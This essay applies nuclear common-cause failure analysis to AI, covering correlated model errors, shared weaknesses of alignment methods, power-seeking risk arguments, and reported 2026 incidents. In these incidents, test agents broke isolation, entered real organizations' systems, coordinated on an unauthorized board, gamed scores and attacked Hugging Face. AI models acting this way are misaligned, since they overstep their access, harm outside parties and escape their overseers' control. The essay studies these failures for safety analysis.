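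Somebody could test whether either checklist predicts real failures by scoring many systems and waiting for failures. Published tests of this kind are scarce, if there are any, because they need so many failures. In a pair of components, a beta of 5% means that about one failure event in 39 disables both. An assessor would need 116 events in a row without a joint failure to reject that value at the usual 5% level. Even if the true beta were 2%, such a run would happen only 31% of the time. One pair of reliable pumps would take thousands of years to fail 116 times. Researchers could pool systems that have similar scores, but plants report only their failures, not the scores.

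Checklists are still useful for comparing two versions of one design, because errors common to both versions largely cancel, but the absolute value a checklist gives is much less trustworthy.

### Modelling causes and defences

Eastern Air Lines Flight 855 lost oil from all three of its engines because mechanics had left out the O-ring seals on each. An assessor using a checklist would have given the airline a low score for maintenance, without finding out how the same mistake came to be repeated on all three engines or what could have prevented that.

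A cause-defence matrix records how well equipment is defended against each cause of failure. Each row is a cause, each column is a defence, and a symbol in each cell marks the defence as strong, weak or absent. The IAEA reproduces two matrices for diesel generators, with rows that include dust on relay contacts, water in the fuel, and a repair to the wrong generator. One covers defences that prevent the failure, such as dust covers and fuel tank drains. The other covers defences that stop it from spreading, such as having different staff work on each generator or doing the work at different times.

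The two kinds of defence affect the beta factor differently. Dust covers reduce single and joint failures alike, so they may leave beta unchanged. Using two maintenance crews doesn't make mistakes rarer, but it lowers beta by making the same mistake on both generators less likely. However, the matrices contain no probabilities, and the IAEA admits that building them for every component takes a lot of time.

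A Bayesian network, a diagram in which probabilities pass along links between causes and effects, can add the numbers. O’Connor and Mosleh, in *A General Cause Based Methodology for Analysis of Common Cause and Dependent* Failures (2014), use three parameters for each cause:

- Q_E is the probability that the harmful condition, such as humid air, is present at a component.
- p is the component's fragility, the probability that it fails if the condition is present.
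- η is the coupling strength, the fraction of such conditions that reach the other components too.

A component then fails from that cause with probability p × Q_E. For two identical components, α₂ for that cause equals p × η. Where failure records exist, analysts can estimate both products from them, but two equations can't determine three unknowns, so p, Q_E or η has to be estimated from another source. O'Connor and Mosleh suggest sensors for environmental conditions, models of human error for maintenance mistakes, or engineers' judgement. For a faulty written procedure, they think it reasonable to set η to 1, since everyone who follows the procedure will make the same mistake.

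The judgement makes no difference for a pair of components, because only the product of p and η matters, but it matters a lot for three. INL's α₂ for environmental failures of motor-driven pumps is 0.0347. If η is 1, p must be 0.0347, and a third pump in the same humid room has a 3.5% chance of failing after the first two have failed. If η is 0.1, p is 0.347, and the chance is 35%. Both sets of values fit the data on pairs perfectly. Analysts had the same problem with the mapping-up factor ρ, and the network doesn't solve it.

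Unlike the alpha factor model, the network can link different kinds of equipment. O'Connor and Mosleh's example has two diesel generators and three pumps in two trains, either of which can cool the plant. The first train has one pump and the second has two. Both generators and the first two pumps share a room and a maintenance team, while the third pump has a different room and team. Each generator fails with probability 0.006 and each pump with probability 0.00204.

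| What the analyst knows | Chance of losing both trains, independent failures | Chance with the network |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing has failed yet | 0.000048 | 0.00022 |
| The first train's pump has failed | 0.0060 | 0.038 |

The failed pump raises the estimate for the generators because the shared maintenance team, or something in the room, may have caused the failure. An alpha factor for pumps would not raise it, since the generators are in another component group. But O'Connor and Mosleh leave the choice of dependence values for this example to a later paper, so the sixfold increase in the second row illustrates the method and is not evidence about real plants. They describe the factors in earlier qualitative methods as usually subjective, and for new equipment their own parameters are largely subjective too. Their method does, however, let a critic dispute one link, such as the shared team,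 instead of a total score.

### Several teams, one system

When analysts set values by judgement, it matters whether different analysts would choose the same ones. In the 1980s, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre at Ispra in Italy ran a series of exercises to find out. *Insights from the benchmark exercises and impact on methodological development* (Poucet, 1991) lists four, on system reliability, common-cause failure, human reliability and accident sequences.

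For the common-cause exercise, ten teams analysed the auxiliary feedwater system of the Grohnde reactor in Germany. They worked on the same problems, then compared and discussed their results, according to the *European benchmark exercise on common cause failure analysis* (1987). That summary gives no figure for how far apart the ten answers were. The exercise is one of the two on which the IAEA based its remark that the choice of model matters little if the data are consistent.

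One contractor's report, *Benchmark exercise of the European Community on common cause failure* (1986), warns of two errors in applying data to a system with a different number of redundant components, both of which lead to extremely pessimistic results. A simple mistake is to use a beta factor from pairs for the loss of a whole group of four. With the latest generic prior and Q_T at 0.001, this gives a probability of 40 in a million, while INL's prior for groups of four gives about 10 in a million. To prevent this mistake, IEC 61508 multiplies beta by 0.3 for the loss of all four, which would give 12 in a million. The IAEA also found incorrect extrapolations of simple models in several Swedish assessments of systems with many components.

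*Dependency Analysis Guidance* (Becker, Jänkälä and colleagues, 2007) describes a later comparison by nuclear utilities in Finland, Sweden and Germany. It applied three national methods to diesel generators and centrifugal pumps, concentrating on groups of four. The utilities wanted the comparison because an earlier German project had produced rates for large joint failures that they considered too high. The comparison showed that how analysts interpret the data significantly affects the result. Becker and colleagues proposed a formula as a next step, which would turn component condition, timing and shared cause into impact vectors, much as the NRC's does.

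Raw event counts can mislead when the records cover different lengths of time. Finland had recorded 14 joint events in 6 groups of diesel generators, and Germany 9 in 38 groups, so Finland had about ten times as many events per group. But the Finnish records cover more than 20 years and the German ones only five. If every group was under observation for the whole period, the rates are about 0.11 and 0.05 events per group per year, which differ by a factor of 2.4.

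Both exercises suggest that teams can narrow their disagreements by agreeing on the data. The finding that the choice of model hardly matters depends on that agreement, so it doesn't apply to new equipment, which has no data to agree on. Two careful teams could therefore reach widely different estimates for such equipment without either having made a mistake.

### Digital control systems

Digital controllers are the hardest current case. Plants use several copies so that the others still work if one fails, but the copies often run the same program. A worn bearing in one pump is weak evidence of when the bearing in another will fail, whereas a programming error is in every copy from the first day, and the same unusual combination of inputs will trigger it in all of them. Small differences between their sensor readings may keep one copy from failing, but nobody can count on that.

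Software can therefore dominate the combined beta even when it causes few of the failures. Suppose hardware causes 95% of a controller's failures, with a beta of 2%, and software causes 5%, with a beta of 1. The combined beta is 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05, or about 0.07. More than two-thirds of that comes from software, and the 5% share is the number with the least evidence behind it. The IEC checklist doesn't help here, because Annex D covers only hardware.

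In the 2024 fiscal year, the NRC asked INL to find out whether operating experience could support estimates for digital systems. The results are still to come, but Ma and colleagues have distinguished internal from external common-cause failures, and this distinction determines what there is to estimate. An internal failure disables the redundant trains of the digital system itself, as when the same software fault stops all four. An external failure starts in the digital system and affects several pieces of equipment that it controls, perhaps in different systems with different functions.

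Only the internal kind fits the usual definition of a common-cause failure. In the external kind, one controller might wrongly command a pump to stop and a valve to close. The pump and valve are not redundant copies of each other, so no alpha factor covers the pair. Ma and colleagues say analysts should put such dependencies into the plant model explicitly, as they would for a shared power supply. People who worry about common-cause failure in digital systems often have the external kind in mind, so a debate about the right beta factor can miss the problem that concerns them. In principle, an engineer can find the external links by tracing what each controller commands, but no drawing will show how likely the shared software is to contain a fault.

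Explicit models grow quickly with group size. In a group of four, the standard method replaces each component's failure with eight separate events, one for each combination of partners it could fail with. In a group of nine, it needs 256. VTT, the Finnish research centre, modelled a digital control architecture in which some groups had more than eight components. Its analysts kept only common-cause failures and high-level failure events in the plant model and did the complicated calculations separately. The control systems contributed little to the overall risk, but VTT attributes this partly to the simplifications, so a low figure from such a model is weak evidence that the software is safe.

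### Diversity in place of a number

Some engineers conclude that nobody should estimate the probability of a shared software fault. They argue that with no events to learn from, any figure is a guess that looks like a measurement, and a low one gives the owner an excuse to leave out a backup. They would rather assume that the software will fail everywhere at once and provide a different system that can do the same job. American regulation has long favored this approach. A policy the NRC adopted in 1993 requires designers to assume such a failure and show that the plant can cope, if necessary with diverse equipment. IEC 61508 likewise sets requirements for how developers write and check software and does not assign it a failure rate.

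The IAEA's criticism of generic values supports part of this argument. It does not generally recommend relying on them, because they don't show which precautions a plant should take. It describes only one of the defences it lists, diversity, as aimed specifically at common-cause failures.

A risk assessment can't leave the number out. If the fault tree has no event for a shared software fault, the calculation treats its probability as zero, which is the most optimistic value possible. The plant's operators also need some idea of how much risk each backup removes to decide which ones are worth paying for. Diversity is a matter of degree too. The IAEA warns about diverse components that contain identical parts, and two programs written by separate teams from the same faulty specification may contain the same error.

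The two positions are closer than they look, because a diverse backup makes the required software reliability easier to demonstrate. Suppose the chance of losing a safety function must be at most one in a million each time it is needed. With the digital system alone, engineers would need about three million realistic tests without a failure to show with 95% confidence that its software fails no more than once in a million demands. If a hard-wired backup fails once in a hundred demands, independently of the software, the software can fail up to once in ten thousand demands, and 30,000 tests without a failure are enough.

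That saving depends on the backup failing independently of the software. If both rely on the same sensors or the same mistaken specification, the backup might fail one time in ten when the software has failed, and the engineers would then need 300,000 tests. They have no record of the two systems failing together, so they have to choose between one in a hundred and one in ten by judgement.

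## Joint errors and incidents across AI systems

AI researchers have a partial record of joint failures, unlike the engineers with a diverse backup. No AI catastrophe has occurred, but researchers have given the same test questions to hundreds of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and can count how often two models get the same question wrong. This count is useful because developers often have one model check another's work, and the check fails if both make the same mistake.

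Each question put to an AI system is like a demand on a pump, and each wrong answer is like a failure to start. The record of answers also includes all the correct ones, whereas plant reports leave out successful demands.

### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two models answer 1,000 questions and each gets 100 wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 10 questions. Suppose instead that both are wrong on 50. At least one model then fails on 150 questions, so α₂ is 50/150, or 0.33. The second model is wrong on half of the questions that the first gets wrong.

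Researchers usually report a measure of agreement instead. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from one called error consistency:

k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong, and c_exp is the share expected from independent models with the same accuracies. The correction is necessary because two accurate models agree on most questions by being right. In the example, c_obs is 0.90, c_exp is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and k is 0.44. The value of k would be 0 for independent models and 1 for models that always err together.

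Error consistency treats two different wrong answers as agreement. Goel and colleagues therefore propose a measure, CAPA, that counts only matching answers as agreement and can also use the probabilities that the models give to each option. They calculate its chance level by assuming that a mistaken model is equally likely to choose any of the wrong options. If the questions have four options, and the models choose the same wrong one in 30 of their 50 joint errors, c_obs falls to 0.88, c_exp falls to 0.813, and the score is 0.36.

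### How often models err together

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions and 71 models on another 14,042. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time in the first set and 60% in the second, compared with the 13% and 33% expected from random choice among the wrong options. A matching wrong answer suggests that the two failures had the same source, so these figures are closer to evidence for the NRC's shared-cause rating. They don't measure how common joint errors are, because they cover only questions that both models got wrong.

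Choosing models from different companies reduces matching errors only a little. In the second set, models from the same company matched in their errors about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs, after allowing for accuracy. If both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, they matched about 13 points more often. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues know of no public statement linking the two.

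Goel and colleagues found a similar pattern among 130 models. They compared each model with similarly accurate models from other developers, and similarity, measured by CAPA, rose with accuracy. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty is probably not the main explanation.

Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of the trend. When two models both give the right answer to a question with a wrong key, both are marked wrong, and this counts as a joint error. If the key is wrong on 2% of questions, those questions make up about 5% of the errors of a model that scores 60%, but up to 40% of the errors of a model that scores 95%. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checked for such mistakes in a study of 15 small models that made rough numerical estimates. An audit flagged 5.5% of the questions, and removing them changed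 the shared error by 5.3%. That result is reassuring for weak models but less so for strong ones, which make fewer real mistakes.

Other studies cover different tasks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from three developers on 568 forecasting questions. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) had six leading models judge which of two answers was better. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) had five models classify software. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compared models on 62 tasks.

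The table converts each study's correlation r into the number of independent models that would give an equally precise average, using n / (1 + (n − 1) × r) for n models.

| Models and task | Error correlation | Equivalent independent models |
|---|---|---|
| 3 models, forecasting | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| 15 small models, rough estimates | 0.64–0.67 (outliers limited) | 1.5 |
| 5 models, classifying software | 0.52 | 1.6 |
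| 6 models, judging answers | 0.44 | 1.9 |
| Claude and Gemini, 62 tasks | 0.12 | 1.8 |

The forecasting figure overstates how much the models' faults overlap. If two forecasters correctly give an event a 60% chance and it does not happen, both are off by 60 points, so their errors match although neither made a mistake.

Some pairs are nearly independent, such as the Claude and Gemini models in the last row, although other leading models in the same study had correlations averaging 0.90. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, the errors of leading judges had a correlation of 0.07 with those of models whose weights are public. But the public models were less accurate, so an auditor who picks the most independent checker may get a less accurate one.

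Voting among models helps less when their errors are correlated. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which combining models improved reliability by less than half as much as expected if their errors were independent. The paper advises measuring the correlation again whenever a developer updates a model, so AI analysts would have to discard old data even faster than INL does.

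### Shared difficulty

Two models can get the same questions wrong merely because some questions are hard. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 questions are hard, with a 55% chance of error for each model, and the other 900 have a 5% chance. Each model still gets about 100 wrong. Even if the models' errors are independent on every question, both will be wrong on about 32, and error consistency will be 0.25 instead of zero.

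*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that every measure of excess agreement requires this choice of baseline, and that the result also depends on which models and questions the researcher includes. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a separate baseline for each question. It uses the other models' answers to estimate how likely a model is to choose each wrong answer, and counts only the agreement beyond what those estimates predict.

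A baseline of this kind suits a researcher who wants to know whether two models have a common origin. It is less suitable for someone who relies on the second model to catch the first one's mistakes, because when both models get a question wrong, that person has no correct answer, whatever the reason. Similarly, an analyst would still count pump failures caused by a humid room, even though humidity is hard on any pump.

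### When every model is wrong

An average correlation between pairs also understates how often a whole group fails. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 15 leading models on 480 questions, and all 15 were wrong on 16 of them, or 3.3%. The average correlation between pairs was 0.46. A standard statistical model with that correlation predicts that all 15 would fail on 0.11% of the questions, or about half a question. Matching the observed rate would require a correlation of 0.88. The gap remained with only one model from each company.

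On most questions only a few models fail, but on a few questions nearly all of them do. An average over pairs of models hides those few questions. Nuclear analysts have the same problem when they use one average mapping-up factor for both mild shocks, which are like most questions, and severe ones.

The result depends on only 16 questions, however, so errors in the answer key could change it substantially. At the 5.5% rate flagged in the study of small models, about 26 of the 480 answers would be suspect. That rate may not apply to this set of questions, but someone should check the 16 by hand before using the 3.3%.

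### Shared weaknesses of alignment methods

Developers also hope to combine several alignment methods, techniques meant to stop AI systems from causing harm, so that if one fails, another still works. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) examine how far such methods share weaknesses. They imagine ten methods that each fail one time in ten. All ten fail together one time in ten billion if the failures are independent, and one time in ten if they always coincide. The beta factor covers the cases in between, and even a beta of 0.1 gives a joint failure rate of one in a hundred.

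They then check seven methods against seven conditions that could defeat them. Three of the methods are close relatives of current practice. One trains a model on human ratings of its answers, another uses ratings from an AI system, and the third has a weaker supervisor train a stronger model. By Dung and Mai's assessment, five conditions threaten all three methods:

- The capabilities of AI systems become extreme or jump suddenly.
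- A model starts pretending to be aligned early in its training.
- Training on one narrow harmful task makes a model misbehave more widely.
- Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- A model behaves well in training but carries the wrong lesson into new situations.

Dung and Mai see more promise in combining debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, with representation engineering, which changes a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. In their table, only the last condition on the list clearly threatens both techniques.

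The table resembles the cause-defence matrices for diesel generators. It shows where to look for shared weaknesses, but it gives likely and remote conditions the same weight, and two methods that share a weakness will not necessarily both fail when the condition occurs. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory and say it needs revision as evidence arrives.

Existing measurements are relevant to a few of the entries. Goel and colleagues found that AI judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. Training a strong model on a weaker one's answers also produced smaller gains when the two made similar mistakes. These results are evidence that similarity between models weakens methods in which one AI system supervises another, but they don't show how often two whole methods would fail together.

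### Coding the 2026 incidents

In 2026, models from Anthropic and OpenAI entered outside computer systems during security tests. These incidents are the nearest AI equivalent of a plant's failure reports because they are more serious than the ordinary mistakes that test questions measure.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three such incidents, which it describes in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Each test asked a Claude model to find a hidden piece of data in a simulated network, and the instructions said that the model had no internet access. The model did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the contractor whose test environments Anthropic was using. In six runs, Claude models entered the systems of three real organizations, and four of those runs affected the same organization.

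An analyst coding these incidents must first define the component group, and no definition fits well. If the component is the model, the open internet connection is outside its boundary, and INL would leave the incidents out of its estimates, as it did with the power loss at San Onofre. If the component is the isolation around each test, the incidents look more like a common-cause event, with one misunderstanding as the cause and Irregular as the coupling factor. But each test's isolation contains only that test, so the three are not backups for one another.

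The safeguards that did back each other up were of different kinds. Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet and watching the tests live could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely, and that both companies could have reviewed the records more thoroughly. Nothing the companies did caught the problem between April, when the earliest incidents occurred, and late July. Several safeguards failed together, but alpha factors do not apply to a group this varied, just as they would not apply to a pump and a valve.

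The model's own restraint was another safeguard, and it failed to different degrees. Claude Opus 4.7 continued after recognizing that it had reached a real system. Claude Mythos 5 noticed signs that it was on the real internet, then dismissed them. A newer research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real, but it had already broken in. An analyst might assign degradation values of 1.0, 1.0 and 0.5, but no manual defines what 0.5 means for restraint.

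Under the NRC's timing rules, whether these incidents can be a common-cause event depends on whether uneventful runs count as successful tests of the isolation. Thousands of such runs may have come between the incidents, and more than two successful tests would rule out a common-cause event. But an uneventful run doesn't prove that the isolation worked, because the model may never have tried the open connection. If the first real test was Anthropic's review in July, all three incidents fall within one interval and the timing factor is 1.0.

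Irregular may also link incidents at different developers. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, an article on a personal website, reports that OpenAI described other incidents involving Irregular and the UK's AI Security Institute as separate from its main incident. But a contractor that runs many tests will appear in many incidents even if it is as careful as its competitors. An analyst would need to know how many tests each contractor ran to tell whether Irregular is a coupling factor.

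### Shared cause or spread

OpenAI's main incident was much larger. In July 2026, its models bypassed the controls isolating them and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from the nonprofit Redwood Research. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents (copies of a model that each work on a task). About 1,200 of them exchanged messages on an unauthorized message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

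The proportion of agents that took part depends on which ones the analyst counts. About 58% of those that used the board took part, but at most 3.5% of those that OpenAI launched did, assuming "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000. Of the 533 agents already established on the board when the attack began, over 90% took part.

None of these figures can be used as the mapping-up factor ρ, because ρ applies only when failures after a shock are independent. The agents at OpenAI influenced one another, so part of the count may reflect spread between agents.

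There is good evidence of a shared cause. Most of the agents were copies of a single research model. Redwood researcher Greenblatt (2026) says in his summary of the investigation that a second model accounted for only about 5% of the activity. Many agents also had tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and that these 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that a model had solved.

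The evidence that behavior spread between agents is also strong. One agent found a way into Hugging Face on July 11. Another reproduced it and posted it on the board, and hundreds then abandoned other projects to use it. OpenAI's list of contributing factors includes cheating to earn a better score and persisting with impossible tasks, tendencies that copies of one model would share from the start. It also includes communicating without permission and adopting one another's goals, which let behavior spread.

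Separating the two would require a comparison with agents that ran the same model on similar tasks but never found the board. If 2% of those agents had attacked outside systems on their own, most of the 58% would be due to spread. The comparison would be imperfect, because agents that went looking for the board may have been more willing to break rules. METR's analysis covers only agents that used the board, so it doesn't allow this comparison. For now, an analyst should enter the incident as one event, because entering it as 700 separate failures would make it outweigh every other incident on record.

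The Anthropic and OpenAI incidents might belong to a single joint event. Anthropic stresses that OpenAI's models exploited a previously unknown weakness, while Claude used a connection that was already open. Anthropic has an interest in drawing that contrast, but both companies' reports support it. But both companies had switched off or reduced their usual safeguards for the tests, which is a plausible shared cause. An analyst could defend a shared-cause value of either 0.1 or 0.5 on the NRC's scale.

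### Missing counts

Anthropic's figures appear to give a rate of about four runs in 100,000. But the company doesn't say how many of the 141,006 runs had an open connection to the internet. If only 1,000 did, the rate among those would be 0.6%, about 140 times higher. Nuclear analysts would also want data on failures that never became incidents, such as a breach of isolation that a single monitor caught. Without that data, joint failures of the safeguards look more common relative to single failures than they are.

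The number of known incidents also depends on who looks for them. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed its own case, and the two affected organizations that Anthropic had been able to reach had noticed nothing. A developer that has never searched its records would report zero. For their counts to be comparable, AI developers would have to publish how many runs they had searched, which is the equivalent of the observation times in the Nordic handbook.

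Public databases do not fill the gap. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in an international monitor of AI incidents, has an AI-written summary that combines Anthropic's three incidents and gives the number of organizations affected but not the number of runs. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones, and that METR has itself documented dozens more across the major developers.

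Independent investigators depend on the developers for access. OpenAI chose the dates that METR could examine, and it could redact non-public information. METR says that nothing else important to the conclusions was removed, except where the report says so. The agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, which an analyst would most need to know to code the event.

Better records would help estimate how often particular safeguards fail together. Suppose two AI monitors each miss 10% of a model's harmful actions. If their errors are independent, 1% of harmful actions get past both. If their errors have a correlation of 0.44, the value for leading models judging answers, about 5% do. The true figure could be higher still, because the correlation comes from test questions, whereas a harmful model might try to evade the monitors.

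No such count exists for a broad premise such as "AI systems will seek power over people", because it is a single claim about the future and has no repeated trials like the thousands in which a monitor can succeed or fail. The July incident may reasonably make someone more confident that the premise is true, but it can't be used to calculate a frequency.

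## Dependence between the premises of an AI risk argument

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) builds an argument for catastrophe around a premise much like that one. Carlsmith divides the argument into six premises about the years up to 2070 and gives each a probability. He worked for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy at the time and has since joined Anthropic.

| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
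|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, make plans, and understand what gaining power would achieve | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
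| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes of this kind that could happen even if one of the premises were false. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%. He gave only the new total, but raising both 40% premises to 57% would be enough to produce it.

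Multiplying these numbers is valid because each one is conditional:

P(all six) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × … × P(6 | 1 to 5)

The vertical bar means "given". The formula holds however strongly the premises depend on one another, as it did for the two pumps. Any error comes from the numbers put into it, as when the author judges premise 5 as though premises 1 to 4 were still in doubt. Carlsmith himself warns that people may find it hard to imagine how their views would change if the earlier premises had come true, and so may treat the premises as less correlated than they are.

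### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls the general error the multiple-stage fallacy. In his account, quoted in Kaufman (2016), *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, forecasters multiply probabilities without conditioning each one on the earlier stages, overlook other routes to the same result, and prefer middling values, so anyone who lists enough stages can make any event look unlikely. His example is Nate Silver's forecast that Donald Trump would fail at one of six stages on the way to the Republican nomination. Yudkowsky suspects that Silver judged the later stages using his existing view of Trump rather than the view he would have held after watching Trump win the earlier ones.

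An invented example shows how much the missing update can matter. A forecaster gives even odds to two theories. Each of six premises has a 90% chance of being true under the pessimistic theory and a 30% chance under the optimistic one. The forecaster's probability for any one premise is therefore 60%, and raising that to the sixth power gives a 4.7% chance that all six are true. The correct probability is the average of 0.9 to the sixth and 0.3 to the sixth, which is 26.6%, nearly six times as high. Each premise that comes true is evidence for the pessimistic theory, so the correct conditional probabilities rise through the argument from 60% to 75%, 84%, 88%, 89% and 90%.

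Carlsmith's numbers don't rise like this. That alone doesn't show an error, because his premises differ in content and a later one may be harder to satisfy. But Soares, also of MIRI, thinks the later numbers are too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he argues that a writer who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of n premises will end up with an overall estimate near 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 1.6% for six premises and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two. Soares's own numbers for the six premises are 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 69%.

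Carlsmith also wrote a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which gives 4.6%. If his answer depended mainly on the number of premises, halving it should have raised the total about eightfold. The test is weak, though, because he already knew his answer for six premises and tried to keep the two versions consistent. Soares put his own numbers into both versions and got 77% with three premises and 69% with six. He takes this as a sign that he had made the same mistake on a small scale.

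More direct evidence comes from Good Judgment, a forecasting company that put the six premises to superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting world events. Their median answers in 2023 were 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%, which multiply to 0.2%, but their median for the overall probability was 1%, five times as high. Insufficient updating would produce such a gap, but so would a reluctance to answer below 1%. The product of the medians also need not equal the median of the products.

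Carlsmith replies to Soares that some arguments do require many things to be true. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery and then, on New Year's Day, be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, it is right to multiply the probabilities. Compressing an argument into one or two premises can hide how much it requires. To handle dependence, he proposes finding whatever drives several premises and making it a premise of its own. If Trump's skill as a campaigner would carry him through every stage, the forecaster should estimate the probability that he has that skill.

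Yudkowsky also used as an example Kaufman's estimate of the chance that doctors could one day revive a frozen body. Kaufman defends the method more broadly. He says his probabilities were conditional: he thought it unlikely that running a simulation of his brain would cost too much, because a society able to create one would probably have very cheap computing. He also points out that businesses use the same method to estimate what share of potential customers will complete every step of a purchase, and that it works better than guessing the total.

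The business example is weaker support than it looks, because a company can estimate the conditional probability by counting how many people reached the third step and how many of them went on to the fourth. An author who has to imagine premises 1 to 4 coming true has no such count. Still, people also divide up questions outside AI risk. In the discussion below *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, a commenter with forecasting experience says that good forecasters often do this because people tend to overestimate the chance that something will happen.

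The two sides also disagree about which conclusion, catastrophe or survival, should need several premises. Carlsmith restated his argument as a list of ways for humanity to survive, any one of which would be enough, and put the probability of survival at 95%. Soares objects that this reverses the wording but keeps the bias, since middling guesses will now push the probability of survival toward 63 in 64. He suggests writing a survival argument in which everything has to go right: at least 20 years to prepare, an easy technical problem, and a competent research culture. With his illustrative probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the probability of survival is 22.5%. Carlsmith answers that humanity might well survive without all three. His reply is fair, but it is also Yudkowsky's second complaint about arguments for low risk, so both sides need to check that the premises they list are required.

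### How far dependence could move the total

Suppose each of Carlsmith's six numbers were the unconditional probability of its premise. The joint probability would then be at most 40%, because the six premises can't all be true more often than the least likely of them is. It would equal 40% if the two 40% premises were true in exactly the same cases and the other four were true in all of those cases. It could also be zero, because the two 40% premises might never be true together. The product of 5.1% could therefore be too low by a factor of up to 7.8, or far too high.

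For two pumps that each fail one time in a thousand, the same reasoning allows a joint probability anywhere from zero to one in a thousand. Multiplying the two probabilities gives one in a million, which could be too low by a factor of 1,000. In general, the largest possible factor is 1 divided by the product of all the probabilities except the smallest. This factor is very large for rare failures and much smaller for premises rated at 40% or more. Dependence still matters a great deal to the argument, since few people would respond to a 40% risk of catastrophe as they would to a 5% one.

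The unconditional reading is artificial, however, because the later premises refer back to the earlier ones. Premise 5 is about the same power-seeking as premise 4, so it cannot be true unless premise 4 is. Anyone who gave premise 5 a 40% chance without assuming the earlier premises would already have a total close to 40%. A more realistic mistake is to assume the earlier premises but update too little on them. The numbers for premises 2 to 6 could then all be too low, so the 40% limit no longer applies. The only remaining limit is the 65% for premise 1, about 13 times the product.

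### Working through two premises

An assessor can apply the nuclear steps to premises instead of components, although most of the steps then mean something different. The example uses premises 4 and 5 because Carlsmith says he has thought about revising premise 5 to reflect a stronger link between them.

The first step is to screen the premises, as is done for component groups. The assessor can set each premise's probability to 100% in turn and recalculate the overall probability. It rises from 5.1% to 12.8% for premise 3 or 5, to 7.9% for premise 1 or 4, to 6.4% for premise 2, and to 5.4% for premise 6. Premises 2 and 6 are hardly worth further work unless the assessor thinks their probabilities are much too high.

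The assessor then looks for a named cause that would affect both premises, the counterpart of a coupling factor. Carlsmith's candidates include a very fast rise in AI capabilities and a generally incompetent response from society. The example uses weak institutions, because governments and companies that act slowly on warnings would be worse at both preventing a trillion-dollar failure and containing it. All the inputs in this table are invented.

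| | Weak institutions | Strong institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that institutions are like this | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of premise 4 | 90% | 40% |
| Chance of premise 5, given premise 4 | 60% | 20% |

The two averages match Carlsmith's 65% and 40%. If premise 4 has come true, the chance that institutions are weak is 0.45 / 0.65, or 69%. Premise 5 then has a probability of 0.69 × 60% + 0.31 × 20%, or 48%, and the total rises to 6.1%. An assessor who forgot to update on premise 4 would weight the 60% and the 20% equally and get 40% for premise 5. With the same two averages, no shared cause could raise premise 5 above 62% or the total above 7.9%.

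Nuclear analysts would turn to the failure record. For AI risk, the nearest substitute is history, which Carlsmith and Soares both use. Soares calls Covid-19 a $10 trillion warning about pandemics and bets that society will waste it. Carlsmith finds the example fairly compelling but thinks the reactions to Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, which were much smaller disasters, are also instructive. He also mentions climate change, which is still getting worse more than 30 years after a scientific consensus began to form.

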